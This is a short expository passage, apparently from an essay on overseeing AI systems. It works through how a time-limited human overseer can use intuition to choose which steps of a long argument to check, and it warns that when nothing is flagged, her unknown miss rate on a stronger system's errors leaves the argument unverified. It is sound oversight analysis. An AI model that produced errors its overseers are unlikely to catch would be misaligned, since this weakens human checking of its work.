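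People could use intuition here to decide what to check. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them wrong, and an overseer has time to check only 11. If she picks them at random, she has a 5.5% chance of finding the error. If she can judge single steps as well as the overseer in the earlier example judged whole outputs, she will flag about ten good steps and have a 90% chance of flagging the bad one. She will then usually find the error by checking the steps she flagged, and she will learn which of her suspicions were wrong. If she also checks a few unflagged steps, she can learn what she tends to miss.

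Used this way, her intuition doesn't have to be accurate enough to justify accepting the argument. But if she flags nothing, the argument could still contain a kind of error she has never learned to notice. Anyone who treats the absence of a flag as evidence that the argument is sound needs to know how often she has missed errors like the ones this system makes. For a new and stronger system, that rate may be unknown.
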